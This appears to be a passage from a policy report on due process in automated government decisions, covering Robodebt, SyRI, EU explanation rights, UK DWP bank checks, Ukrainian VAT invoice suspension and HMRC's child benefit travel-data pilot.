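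The letter should include a telephone number and explain how to get help. Robodebt's debt notices omitted the compliance helpline. They also did not explain that people could ask for more time, according to the Ombudsman's findings quoted in Junkee's *An Independent Report Has Slammed Centrelink’s “Deficient” Robo-Debt System*.

### The reason for the alert and the data behind it

If the office writes to a woman that she flew to Lisbon on 3 March and that it has no record of a return flight, she can send her return train ticket. A letter that mentions only "a question about your residence" is quick to write and reveals nothing about the office's methods, but she will not know what to answer. She should also be able to see the records themselves, because the error may be in a passport number or a date that the letter does not mention.

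In the SyRI case, the Dutch government withheld its risk model even from the judges. It described the method as a simple decision tree that gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less probable circumstances, and produced a potential hit when the total exceeded a cut-off. The court in The Hague could not verify this description, and found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a resulting notification. Ministry staff checked for false positives, but the court considered this insufficient because the way they made the final selection was also secret.

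The judgment does not require authorities to publish every model. The court objected to the lack of insight into this model because no other legal safeguards made up for it. A government might therefore be allowed to keep some details secret if an independent body could examine them. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what a person can demand after a fully automated decision. A mobile telephone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had weighted certain personal data equally. The information it gave her suggested that she was creditworthy, although the assessment had led to the refusal.

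The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For the welfare office, that could mean writing, "We would not have raised this alert if our records had shown a return journey by 2 June."

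This right applies to decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, so it may not help a recipient whose case an official has properly decided. She can still use the general right of access to check whether the office's data about her are correct.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when officials base the decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A suspension based on the welfare detector would probably qualify, but a tax audit usually would not.

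EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it. It will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027.

### The argument about evasion

Authorities reply that disclosure helps people avoid detection, an argument the Dutch government made about SyRI. The risk is greater when people can easily change the sign that the system looks for without changing the underlying facts. A benefit recipient who knows that the office checks flight records can leave the country by car. But a farmer who mows a meadow because satellites can detect mowing has done what the subsidy rules require, so disclosing the satellite check does no harm.

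The objection is also much weaker for facts about one person than for general rules. The office can show a recipient the record of her flight without revealing how many days abroad trigger an alert. It can publish the types of data it uses but keep the exact thresholds confidential, or release old thresholds once it has replaced them. Random checks, such as those German tax offices must carry out, also help.

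Where details must remain secret, a court or auditor can examine them. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved. The case did not concern evasion, but a similar procedure could address that risk. EU law also allows legislatures to restrict access rights for purposes such as taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

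The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended making business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny. An expert can discover that a program ignores train journeys but would not know that a particular recipient came home by train. Expert scrutiny is therefore a good remedy for secrecy about the model, but the recipient still needs the facts of her own case.

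### Time to answer

A short deadline limits overpayments and keeps cases from piling up. At 100 euros a week, allowing 30 days instead of 14 costs the welfare office up to 229 euros for each recipient who has really moved. A longer deadline gives a recipient time to get a letter from a hospital or a former landlord. The office could ask for a first reply within 14 days, by telephone if the recipient prefers, and then allow another 30 days for documents.

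The office also has to decide how to treat people who don't answer its letters. Treating silence as an admission, as Michigan's MiDAS system could, makes cases easy to close, but a recipient may have moved abroad, or may be ill, unable to read the letter or afraid of it. The office should try a telephone call and a second address before it decides without her.

### Should the payment continue while the case is open?

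Suppose 8,255 alerts remain after the clerk's comparison, of which 4,275 are correct, and each case takes four weeks. If the office continues payments during that time, it pays 1.71 million euros to people who have moved. If it suspends them, it withholds 1.59 million euros from 3,980 people who are entitled to the money.

Suspending a payment harms a household more than overpaying a similar sum harms the office. The office can recover some of its overpayments, but a household that has missed four weeks' income may already be behind on rent. Suspension also pressures people to accept a wrong result quickly, or makes them look for documents when they have the least time to spare. British parents faced this when officials suspended their child benefit.

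There are good arguments for suspending some payments. Money sent abroad may be hard to recover. A recipient who has lost her entitlement without realising it will have to repay more if the payments continue, perhaps from a smaller income. If payments always continue until the case ends, some people will have a reason to prolong it.

The office can deal with most of these problems without suspending everyone's payments. It can set a time limit for its own decision, tell the recipient that she may have to repay the money, and let her pause the payments. Payments should continue until an official has considered her answer, but the office could suspend them earlier if she confirms that she has moved or if strong evidence from a separate source shows that she has.

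An authority has more reason to wait when it wants to recover an old debt, because the sum does not grow every week. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia not start or continue recovery while a person disputes a debt or has asked for a review, unless a law expressly allows it. The Commission did not make the same recommendation for current payments, where delay can increase the loss.

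### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle a question. An authority may want to place it on the recipient, who knows where she has been and may have the documents, but it is difficult to prove that something did not happen. A recipient who never left the country has no ticket to prove it, and may have no wage records or tenancy agreement either.

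The welfare office could divide the burden according to who is in a better position to prove each fact.

| Fact in dispute | Who should prove it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient left on 3 March | The office | Border or airline record, checked against her identity |
| She has settled abroad | The office | End of her tenancy, foreign residence registration |
| She was away for medical treatment | The recipient | Hospital letter or appointment card |
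| She had undeclared wages in a given week | The office | The employer's payroll record for that week |

The recipient should still have to answer reasonable questions, but the office should not treat a weak answer alone as proof of its case. Where another organisation holds the evidence, the office should offer to request it with her permission, because it has staff and legal powers and she may have only a telephone with no credit. The office should also accept different types of evidence, since a hospital may take months to write a letter but can confirm an admission date by telephone.

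### Robodebt: how an average became a debt

Robodebt placed almost all of this work on recipients. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) dates the scheme from about July 2015 to November 2019, including an early phase before the full launch in 2016. The department used a method called income averaging, which took a person's income data from the tax office, spread the income evenly over a period and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight.

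A hypothetical recipient earned 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and received benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Her income for the year was 13,000 dollars, an average of 500 dollars a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 150 dollars a fortnight, a program that uses this average will calculate an overpayment of 175 dollars a fortnight, or 2,275 dollars in total, even though she owes nothing.

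Robodebt's income averaging gave the right answer if someone earned the same amount every fortnight, but many recipients had casual or intermittent work. A judge later said that the problem should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials responsible. Robodebt treated the average as proof of a debt unless the recipient showed otherwise, when officials could reasonably have used it as a signal to check the record.

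Before Robodebt, departmental staff examined a selection of discrepancies themselves and could legally require records from employers and banks. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the discrepancy, typically with payslips or bank statements. Some would have needed payslips from employers that had since closed. If a recipient did not supply enough information, the department decided that she owed the calculated amount. It could then take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, and it also used private debt collectors.

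Australia's federal government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly 4,070 dollars each. It recovered about 751 million dollars from about 381,000 of them.

There were legal warnings about the scheme from the start. In 2014, lawyers at the department responsible for social security policy pointed out that the law required assessments to use actual fortnightly income. A minute to ministers in February 2015 repeated the department's advice that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet left out income averaging and falsely said that how income was assessed would stay the same. The tribunal that heard welfare appeals later rejected averaging in many cases, but the scheme continued.

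Outside scrutiny did not stop the automated debt system either. *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, April 2017) identified problems with usability, transparency and communication. The minister, Alan Tudge, said the report showed that the system calculated debts accurately. Two months later, the Parliament of Australia (2017) published an inquiry report with a section on "Reversal of onus of proof".

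The Commonwealth eventually admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge approved a settlement and declared that debt decisions were "not validly made" if they relied only on averaging, without other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly income. He considered it fundamental that the state should have a proper legal basis before claiming a debt, particularly from people with far fewer resources and less information.

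About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the Robodebt class action were ineligible for payment under the 2021 settlement because the Commonwealth had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided. This suggests that the comparison found some real overpayments, although the court did not determine how many of those debts were correct.

### Australian law since the Royal Commission

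The Royal Commission made two main recommendations on automated decisions. It wanted the government to consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites and expert access to the rules. It also wanted the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit the technology and fairness of automated decision-making.

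Neither appears to have become law by September 2026. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on the framework until January 2025 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2024). In mid-2026 the Attorney-General was still responsible for developing the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Hamilton's *Robodebt Royal Commission* points out that most of the Commission's other proposals need no legislation.

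Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess risks and explain automated decisions. The bill would also generally prohibit automating discretionary judgements.

A government bill on disability insurance would instead allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, said on LinkedIn that automated decisions under the bill would be harder to review. In August, Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that the bill had passed a vote in Parliament.

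### A hearing and a decision with reasons

A hearing can take place in writing, by telephone or in person. Written answers take little staff time and leave a clear record, but people often omit facts because they do not know which facts matter. A 15-minute call about each of the 8,255 remaining alerts would take about 2,060 hours, or the work of 1.4 full-time officials. If that is too much, the office could call only those facing an adverse action, and offer a meeting to anyone who finds the telephone difficult. Waiting for people to request a call would save more time but miss some of those who most need help.

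The official who hears the recipient must be able to change the result, which Australia's aged-care assessors cannot do. iTnews describes older people there who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened, and the algorithm then placed them on a lower level of support. The office could also assign a disputed welfare case to an official who did not make the first decision. This gives the recipient a fresh judgement, but the new official has to read the file from the beginning.

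Standard paragraphs work well for explaining the law in a written decision, because they save time and lawyers can check them once. For each case, the official should add the facts she relied on, how she calculated any debt, and why the recipient's answer did not change the result. In the averaging example, a line showing 13,000 dollars divided by 26 would have let the recipient see the mistake. If the payment continues, two sentences telling the recipient that the case is closed are enough.

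### Appeal

An internal review is usually quicker and cheaper than an appeal to an independent tribunal, and it can correct a wrong date within days. But internal reviewers may share the authority's mistaken view of the law. The recipient should therefore be able to appeal to a tribunal afterwards, and the authority should not be able to delay the appeal by leaving the internal review unfinished.

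A successful appeal may help only the person who brings it, as happened with the tribunal's decisions against income averaging. The Royal Commission recommended publishing important first-instance decisions and setting up a system to alert senior officials to cases that raise significant legal or policy issues. An authority that loses an appeal over a calculation should check how many other people received the same calculation and correct their cases without waiting for them to appeal.

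### Correcting the record

After clearing a recipient, the office can delete the alert or keep it with a note that it was false. Deletion prevents another official from treating an old alert as evidence against her. But the office needs records of some false alerts to measure its errors and to avoid raising the same alert next year. It could keep the annotated alert in a restricted file for quality checks and remove it from the records that caseworkers and other agencies use.

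The office must also correct the source, or ask the body that holds it to do so. If the travel database still lacks a return journey, a different agency may flag the recipient next month. When an authority corrects personal data, the GDPR generally requires it to tell everyone it has passed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The recipient should get written confirmation so she does not have to prove her case again.

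### Repayment and compensation

An authority can repay everyone affected by a fault or wait for claims. Waiting avoids payments to people whose cases are unclear, but people who have moved or do not understand the mistake will lose money. When the authority knows whom it charged and how much it took, it should repay them automatically. Australia's federal government promised to refund the roughly 751 million dollars it had recovered through income averaging, and had returned 707.9 million by the time of the 2021 settlement.

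A refund does not cover the interest on a loan or the effects of months of anxiety. The 2021 settlement added 112 million dollars, less than 300 dollars for each of the about 394,000 eligible people before legal costs were deducted. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents about what officials had known, and two members of the class action sought to reopen the case. They claimed misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully and caused harm.

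In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to 548.5 million dollars, including 475 million for compensation and up to 60 million for administration. Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Fixed payments are quick and spare people from describing painful events, but they cannot reflect large losses. Individual assessments can reflect such losses, but they require more evidence and a longer wait.

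People who repaid money they did not owe can receive 1,750 dollars without proving any loss. Those who repaid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount recovered, can receive 1,000 dollars if they show that the debt claim harmed them. People assessed individually can receive up to 50,000 dollars for a recognised psychiatric illness, as well as compensation for other losses. Close relatives who developed such an illness because of a person's death can also claim if a Robodebt contributed materially to that death.

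The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost of the scheme at more than 2.4 billion dollars.

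## Treating third parties fairly

The second Robodebt settlement lets some close relatives claim compensation, although the government never sent them a debt notice. Most remedies help only the person the system flagged, even when the same mistake causes other people to lose money or privacy. Those other people fall into four groups.

| Group | Example | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bystanders, whom the system records although nobody is looking for them | A benefit recipient who has never left the country, but whose travel records the detector reads | Loss of privacy |
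| Linked people, who share an address, an account or a family tie with a flagged person | A brother who holds a joint account with her | Suspicion and unwanted checks |
| Dependants, who rely on what the flagged person may lose | Her children | Loss of income or care |
| Trading partners, who do business with a flagged business | A printer whose paper supplier is under suspicion of tax fraud | Lost money and delay |

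The passengers filmed by French station cameras were bystanders. Some people belong to more than one group. For example, a husband whose wife's benefit goes into their joint account is linked to her and probably also needs the money.

### Why appeals rarely help them

An appeal normally starts with a decision addressed to a particular person. In a hypothetical case, a welfare office suspends a recipient's payment and sends her a letter with the reason and the deadline for objecting. Her landlord gets no letter and may first hear of the suspension when the rent doesn't arrive. He usually can't appeal, even if he can prove that she still lives in his flat, because he is not a party to her case. A bystander has nothing to appeal against, because the office has made no decision about him.

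The recipient's appeal may protect the others, but only if she brings one. If she is too ill to answer the letter, her children lose the money too. Her interests may also differ from those of the others. A brother may want to prove that the savings in a joint account are his, while she would rather not discuss the account.

Data protection law gives third parties some rights, such as the right to ask for a copy of their data, but to use them they first have to suspect that the authority holds data about them. The GDPR generally requires an organisation that gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned to inform that person. This duty does not apply where a law expressly provides for obtaining the data and protects the person's interests, and many monitoring systems are based on such a law.

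Writing to every third party would cause its own problems, because a letter to a brother could reveal that his sister is under investigation. An authority therefore has to protect most third parties through the design of the system, without relying on them to complain.

### What British banks search for

The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has begun to use banks to check benefit recipients. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 gives it powers to do this for Universal Credit, Pension Credit, and Employment and Support Allowance. DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) explains the procedure.

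DWP sends a bank a notice with "eligibility indicators", which are signs that a payment may be wrong. For example, people with more than £16,000 in savings generally cannot get Universal Credit, so a notice may ask for accounts above that amount. It may also use a lower figure, because savings between £6,000 and £16,000 reduce the payment. According to Flanagan's *Can the DWP really check your bank account?*, another indicator is signs that someone has spent more than four weeks abroad while receiving Pension Credit. DWP does not intend to publish the full list.

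The law forbids DWP from giving the bank any claimant's name, so the bank searches all personal accounts that receive one of the three benefits, along with the holder's other current, savings and investment accounts at the same bank. It checks these accounts both separately and together, so £10,000 in one and £7,000 in another would exceed a £16,000 limit. But each bank searches only its own records, so someone with £15,000 at each of two banks would not match.

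For each match, the bank sends the account details, the holder's name and date of birth, and how the account met the indicator. This may include balances and the dates of transactions abroad, according to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?*. The bank must not reveal what someone bought, for how much or from whom, or send sensitive data such as religious beliefs. It must not send information more than a year old, except the date the account most recently began to match. A single notice can require repeated reports for up to a year.

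### Account holders who claim nothing

Because the bank doesn't know who the claimant is, it will also report people who have never claimed a benefit. These include appointees, who manage a claim for somebody else, and landlords who receive a tenant's housing costs directly.

| Account holder | What the bank may report if the indicators match |
|---|---|
| Shares the joint account that receives the benefit | The joint account and other accounts of both holders |
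| Shares a different joint account with the person who receives the benefit | That joint account, but none of his other accounts |
| Appointee who receives the benefit in her own account | That account and her linked accounts |
| Private landlord who receives rent from DWP in a personal account | That account and his linked accounts |

Suppose a woman has her Universal Credit paid into an account she shares with her brother, who lives elsewhere and has £30,000 in savings at the same bank. The bank may report his savings, although they do not count towards her claim. If she had the benefit paid into an account in her name only, the bank could still report the joint account but not his savings account.

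When a report arrives, DWP compares the account holder with its records of the claimant. If the two are different people and the information is irrelevant to the claim, DWP may not pass it to the teams that handle claims and must destroy it once it serves no purpose. The savings of a partner in the same household may be relevant, because Universal Credit is a household benefit. The code sets no fixed number of days for comparing the records or destroying the information.

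There is an exception for people who claim one of these benefits themselves. If a daughter manages her mother's Pension Credit and also receives Universal Credit, DWP may use the report to check her own claim. Helping her mother has given the bank another reason to search her accounts, although DWP would say that she has to meet the same rules as any other claimant.

### What an official must do first

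A bank's report cannot by itself change anyone's benefit. Before suspending a payment or changing an entitlement, DWP must consider all the relevant information it holds, such as the savings the claimant declared, any travel she reported, and whether the rules exempt part of her money, as they may for a compensation payment. The same duty applies before DWP uses its investigative powers to demand information about a suspected offence. DWP staff, not software, must make decisions about further enquiries and benefits.

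This is a useful safeguard, but it covers only what DWP already knows. Sullivan, in *Benefits and banks*, an analysis for the Child Poverty Action Group, points out that the Act does not require officials to make further enquiries, so they could, in principle, decide without speaking to the claimant. She also notes that the code's guidance on savings overlooks money that a claimant holds in trust for someone else. If a woman has £5,000 of her own and holds £12,000 in trust for a disabled nephew, the bank would see £17,000. A telephone call could establish whose money it is and protect the nephew as well as her.

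DWP does not routinely tell account holders that a bank has reported them. It contacts claimants if it needs to check something, and explains what information prompted the contact. A landlord or appointee whose data DWP discards will probably hear nothing. Anyone may ask DWP or the bank for their own data, or complain to DWP and then to the data protection regulator. They can also take a complaint to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, but only through a member of Parliament.

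Claimants can challenge a decision on entitlement in the usual way, but they cannot appeal against a suspension. According to Sullivan, they can ask DWP to restart the payment, citing hardship if appropriate, or seek judicial review. Banks can challenge a notice more simply. They have 14 days to ask DWP to review it, and may appeal to a tribunal on the grounds that they should not have received it, that it breaks the rules or that compliance is unduly onerous. They need not comply during the review, or normally during the appeal. Account holders whose information is covered by a notice have no comparable way to stop it.

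### The argument over the bank checks

The government argues that DWP has no other timely source for these facts. DWP can check wages against tax records, but it relies on what people report about savings and time abroad, as DWP (2025) explained while the bill was before Parliament. DWP estimates in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that these two kinds of fraud and error cost £1.5 billion in 2025–26 for Universal Credit and Pension Credit. Early checks should also keep honest mistakes from growing into large debts. DWP expects to treat most overpayments it finds as errors and very few as fraud.

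DWP expects to save £1.2 billion by 2030–31. If that is the total from the first notice onwards, it comes to about £270 million a year, less than a fifth of the estimated annual loss. The junior minister Western (2025) had earlier given Parliament a figure of £940 million over five years.

Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objected to the bill as mass financial surveillance on an unprecedented scale. That description fits the banks' search better than their reports to DWP. Banks have to examine the accounts of everyone who receives these benefits, most of whom are under no suspicion, but they report only the accounts that match. The ban on transaction details also limits what DWP receives. Still, some of the people in those reports will have no connection with the claim except that money passed through their account.

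Sullivan is more concerned about what happens after the bank's report. DWP added no special safeguards for vulnerable people to the code, arguing that under its existing procedures it considers hardship before a suspension. But the Child Poverty Action Group regularly receives reports of long suspensions and of wrong decisions after reviews of Universal Credit claims. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for Parliament, reports in *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* that DWP had wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid, partly because of its own flawed guidance. So even if a bank sends accurate data, DWP could apply the wrong rule to it.

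Nobody has yet published the precision of the bank reports. Existing Universal Credit reviews find a payment error in 21% of cases, according to research described in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The rate for bank reports may be higher, because a high balance is direct evidence of savings, or lower, because the money may belong to somebody else or be exempt.

### The first notice and the independent reviewer

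The *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations* (2025) brought the powers into force two months after the Act passed in December 2025. DWP published the required code in May 2026 and issued its first notice on 26 October. It is starting with a small number of banks, in what it calls a test-and-learn phase, and plans to work with the 15 biggest. During this phase it will examine data quality, the burden on its staff and ways to reduce false alerts.

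An independent reviewer must report every year on whether DWP and the banks have followed the rules and whether the power has helped identify incorrect payments. The government must publish the report and put it before Parliament. IBTimes UK's *DWP Bank Account Checks Could Reach Pensioners' and Claimants' Linked Accounts* describes the rollout but does not name a reviewer. The first review covers the 12 months after the measure came into force, so it will probably include little more than three months of actual use.

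The reviewer does not have to assess the ordinary procedures that follow a bank's report, where Sullivan expects most of the harm, but the code allows the reviewer to consider other matters. The reviewer could usefully count how many people in the reports were not claimants and check how long DWP kept their data. The Public Accounts Committee has asked DWP to report annually on how often it uses its new powers and with what effect. Western (2026) reports in *Social Security Benefits* that DWP has also promised to update its impact assessment within a year of the Act's passage.

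### Ukraine: a buyer waits for the seller

In the British checks, third parties mainly lose privacy. Ukraine's control of value added tax (VAT) can cost them money straight away.

Businesses add VAT to their sales and pay it to the state, after deducting the VAT they have paid to their own suppliers. Fraudsters can exploit this deduction, called a tax credit, by issuing invoices for goods that don't exist, or by charging VAT and disappearing before they pay it to the state. If the buyer then claims the credit, the state gives back tax it never received.

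In Ukraine, a buyer can generally claim a VAT credit only after the seller has registered the invoice in a central electronic register. Since 2017, software has checked invoices against risk criteria before registration. It may, for example, suspend the invoice of a seller that appears to have sold more of a product than it bought. The seller can then send explanations and documents to a commission of tax officials, which decides whether to register the invoice.

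In a hypothetical example, a printer buys paper for 100,000 hryvnias plus 20,000 in VAT, and sells brochures for 150,000 plus 30,000 in VAT. The printer would normally owe the state the 10,000 difference. If software suspends the paper supplier's invoice, the printer owes 30,000 for that period, even though the paper arrived and the printer has paid for it in full.

The printer also cannot control how long this lasts. The supplier has up to 365 days after the taxable sale to send its explanations, and the commission's deadline of a few working days starts only once it has sent them. A supplier that has already been paid may be in no hurry. The printer could sue it for damages, or agree in future contracts to withhold the VAT until the invoice is registered. Withholding the VAT protects the buyer, but it leaves an honest seller short of cash when the software wrongly suspends its invoice.

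Suppose the software suspends 10,000 such invoices, and the commission later registers 8,000 of them after an average of 60 days. The buyers on those 8,000 invoices have gone without 160 million hryvnias in credits during the delay. If they borrow the money at 15% a year, the delay costs them about 3.9 million in interest. The state has refused 40 million in credits on the other 2,000 invoices, though some of those may have failed only because an honest seller lacked the right documents.

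On these figures, the state could pay the 8,000 buyers their interest and still keep most of the money. If it doesn't pay them, the suspension looks cheaper to the tax office than it is, because the buyers bear part of the cost. But interest would not help a small firm that could not borrow and missed its payroll.

The argument for suspending first is that a fraudulent seller may vanish within weeks and some buyers are accomplices. EU law allows a tax authority to act against accomplices directly. In *Kittel* (2006), the Court of Justice held that a buyer can lose the deduction if objective evidence shows that it knew, or should have known, that its purchase was connected with fraud. This test depends on the buyer's own conduct, but it takes longer to apply than an automatic suspension. An authority might combine the two by holding the credit for a short fixed period, then releasing it unless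 it has evidence against the buyer.

Poland's STIR system, which analyses bank data for signs of tax fraud, can affect people other than the business under suspicion. The head of the tax administration can block a business's accounts for up to 72 hours and extend the block to as long as three months, so employees may go unpaid. Polish law lets the head release money for wages and child maintenance, but the business has to request it. It would be safer to let employees ask as well, since the owner may have disappeared.

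### Collecting less and deleting sooner

Bystanders are best protected when the authority does not receive their data. While the British bill was before Parliament, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asked for more guidance to ensure that banks share only the minimum data necessary. A bank could report that a claimant's savings exceed £16,000 without giving the balance. DWP would have to ask the claimant for the exact amount, but only in the cases it decided to pursue.

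DWP could further reduce the data it collects by asking in two steps. Banks would first send only account numbers, and DWP would remove those it recognised as belonging to landlords and appointees, then request names and balances for the rest. This would mean more work for the banks, and Parliament would probably have to change the law, because the second request would contain personal data. The present ban on personal data in requests keeps claimants' details from the banks, but it also leads banks to send DWP more information about people who claim nothing.

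Data that an authority receives needs a deletion date. If a rule only requires the authority to delete irrelevant data when it is no longer needed, the office holding the data decides when that is. A limit of seven days after the first comparison would be easier to check.

An agency that deletes unflagged records has to keep enough of them to check at random for cases the system missed. The invented welfare office has 975,600 recipients without an alert. It could choose 2,000 of them at random for a quality check and delete the travel data of the other 973,600. Staff should use the sample only for this check and delete it afterwards.

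### Links as evidence

A link to a flagged person can suggest where to look, but it should never be enough for an adverse action against the linked person, because any errors in the original alert affect them too.

Suppose each of the welfare office's 24,400 flagged recipients shares an address with one other recipient who has no alert. Suppose also that the link is strong, so that half of those who live with someone who has moved abroad have moved too, compared with the usual 0.5% of everyone else. Only 4,500 of the original alerts are correct, so about 2,250 of the people linked to them have moved, plus about 100 of the 19,900 linked to incorrect alerts. That is 2,350 out of 24,400, or 9.6%, about half the precision of the original alerts.

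The office should have separate evidence about the linked person before it opens a case against him. It should also keep the link out of any later risk score, or he may reappear in the queue each year for the same reason. Ukraine's tax service has allowed a weaker standard, under which buying from firms involved in risky transactions can count towards classifying the buyer as risky. This may uncover a network of accomplices, but it can also extend one mistaken suspicion to a chain of honest firms.

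### Dependants in the decision

Dependants are harmed by an action even when the alert is correct. The threshold for acting has to allow for this. The earlier rule used the cost of acting wrongly (A), the cost of wrongly not acting (B) and the probability that the alert is correct (p). Let C be the harm to the recipient's dependants, which occurs whether or not the alert is correct. Suspension is then the better choice when:

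(1 − p) × A + C < p × B

which gives:

p > (A + C) ÷ (A + B)

With the earlier costs of 600 and 400 euros, the threshold was 60%. If a suspension also does 100 euros' worth of harm to the recipient's children, the threshold rises to 70%. If that harm is 400 euros, the threshold reaches 100%, and suspension would not be the less costly choice even if the office were certain about the recipient. The office should then look for a different action, such as paying the rent directly or withholding only part of the benefit.

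When an entitlement has ended, the law may leave the office no choice but to stop the payments. The official can still check who else depends on the money and help them claim what they are due before the last payment. She could use a short list of questions about children, people who need care, rent and anyone whose money passes through the account. Officials should ask the same questions when making decisions on debt. Under the 2025 Act, DWP can ask a court to take away the driving licence of someone who owes at least £1,000, and that person may be the only driver for a disabled partner.

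### A separate way to object

Third parties need a procedure that does not depend on the flagged person's appeal. The welfare office could let anyone ask whether it holds data about them, correct that data, and object to its use, while showing them only their own data. The landlord could then submit a signed tenancy agreement without learning why the office had questions about his tenant, and the brother could prove which savings were his.

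Some people would use this route to help a fraud, for example by claiming that a flagged person's savings belonged to them. The official should check their evidence as she would any other, and she need not wait for it if the money is about to disappear. But a third party who stands to lose money, like the Ukrainian buyer, should get a notice, a deadline for the authority's answer and a right to appeal in his own name. In the printer's case, a delivery note and a payment record might settle within days whether the paper was real.

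## Piloting a system, scaling it up and stopping it

DWP is starting its bank checks with a small number of banks, so that any faults will affect fewer people while it looks for problems. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the United Kingdom's tax authority, also started with a small pilot, in 2024, when it began using travel records to find child benefit claimants who had left the country. The pilot seemed a success, but in the larger 2025 rollout HMRC stopped payments to about 14,400 people who were entitled to them. HMRC had changed the process since the pilot, but the piloted version also stopped people's payments before asking them anything.

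### Why HMRC turned to travel records

HMRC pays child benefit to around 6.9 million families and spent £13.3 billion on it in 2024–25. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. Someone can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. If the family emigrates without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years.

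In 2021 HMRC began discussing a solution with the Home Office, which is responsible for borders and holds the passenger details that airlines and other carriers collect before a journey. These details show only that somebody intended to travel, so a person who cancels at the last minute may still appear to have left. Before the pilot, the Home Office advised HMRC that the records could not establish where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

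### The 2024 pilot

HMRC obtained the records under the Digital Economy Act, which requires a pilot first. The pilot ran from March to December 2024 and had six stages:

1. HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants.
2. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, meaning claimants whose flight records suggested an absence of at least 12 weeks.
3. HMRC removed 79 of them, for example because the claimant had died or no longer received the benefit.
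4. Experienced compliance staff searched the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax. They removed another 527 people, about 12% of the original matches, who appeared to have a continuing job in the UK.
5. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, suspended their payments immediately and asked them for evidence that they lived in the UK.
6. It found 2,245 of them, or 61%, ineligible and 1,411 eligible.

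The employment check was valuable because it used a separate source from the travel records. It also required judgement, because staff had to allow for gaps in pay, occupational pensions and foreign employers, and a company director's salary was weaker evidence of living in the UK. The check could not help self-employed people, who do not appear in PAYE.

The pilot compared well with HMRC's other child benefit enquiries, which found fraud or error in about 50% of cases. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. It expected the full programme to save £14 for every £1 spent, while the government usually asks for at least £3.

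HMRC also took the 61% as support for suspending payments at the outset, but it means that 39% of the people whose payments were suspended were entitled to the money. At the costs assumed for the invented welfare office, where a suspension needed a probability of 60%, the pilot would have cleared the threshold by one percentage point.

The success rate also seems to have fallen after the pilot ended. In November 2025, HMRC was still describing nearly three-quarters of the pilot enquiries as non-compliant, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later reversed on appeal. If the 2,245 are those left after the reversals, HMRC had originally found about 2,610 people ineligible,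 or 71%. An authority should therefore wait for the appeals before it uses a pilot's results to plan a rollout, whereas HMRC had already secured funding for its rollout in autumn 2024 on the basis of interim results.

### Three changes before the rollout

Operational staff, analysts and policy staff agreed two changes at a workshop in May 2025, and a third change happened by accident. The agreed changes moved the employment check from the start of the process to the end and lengthened the letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

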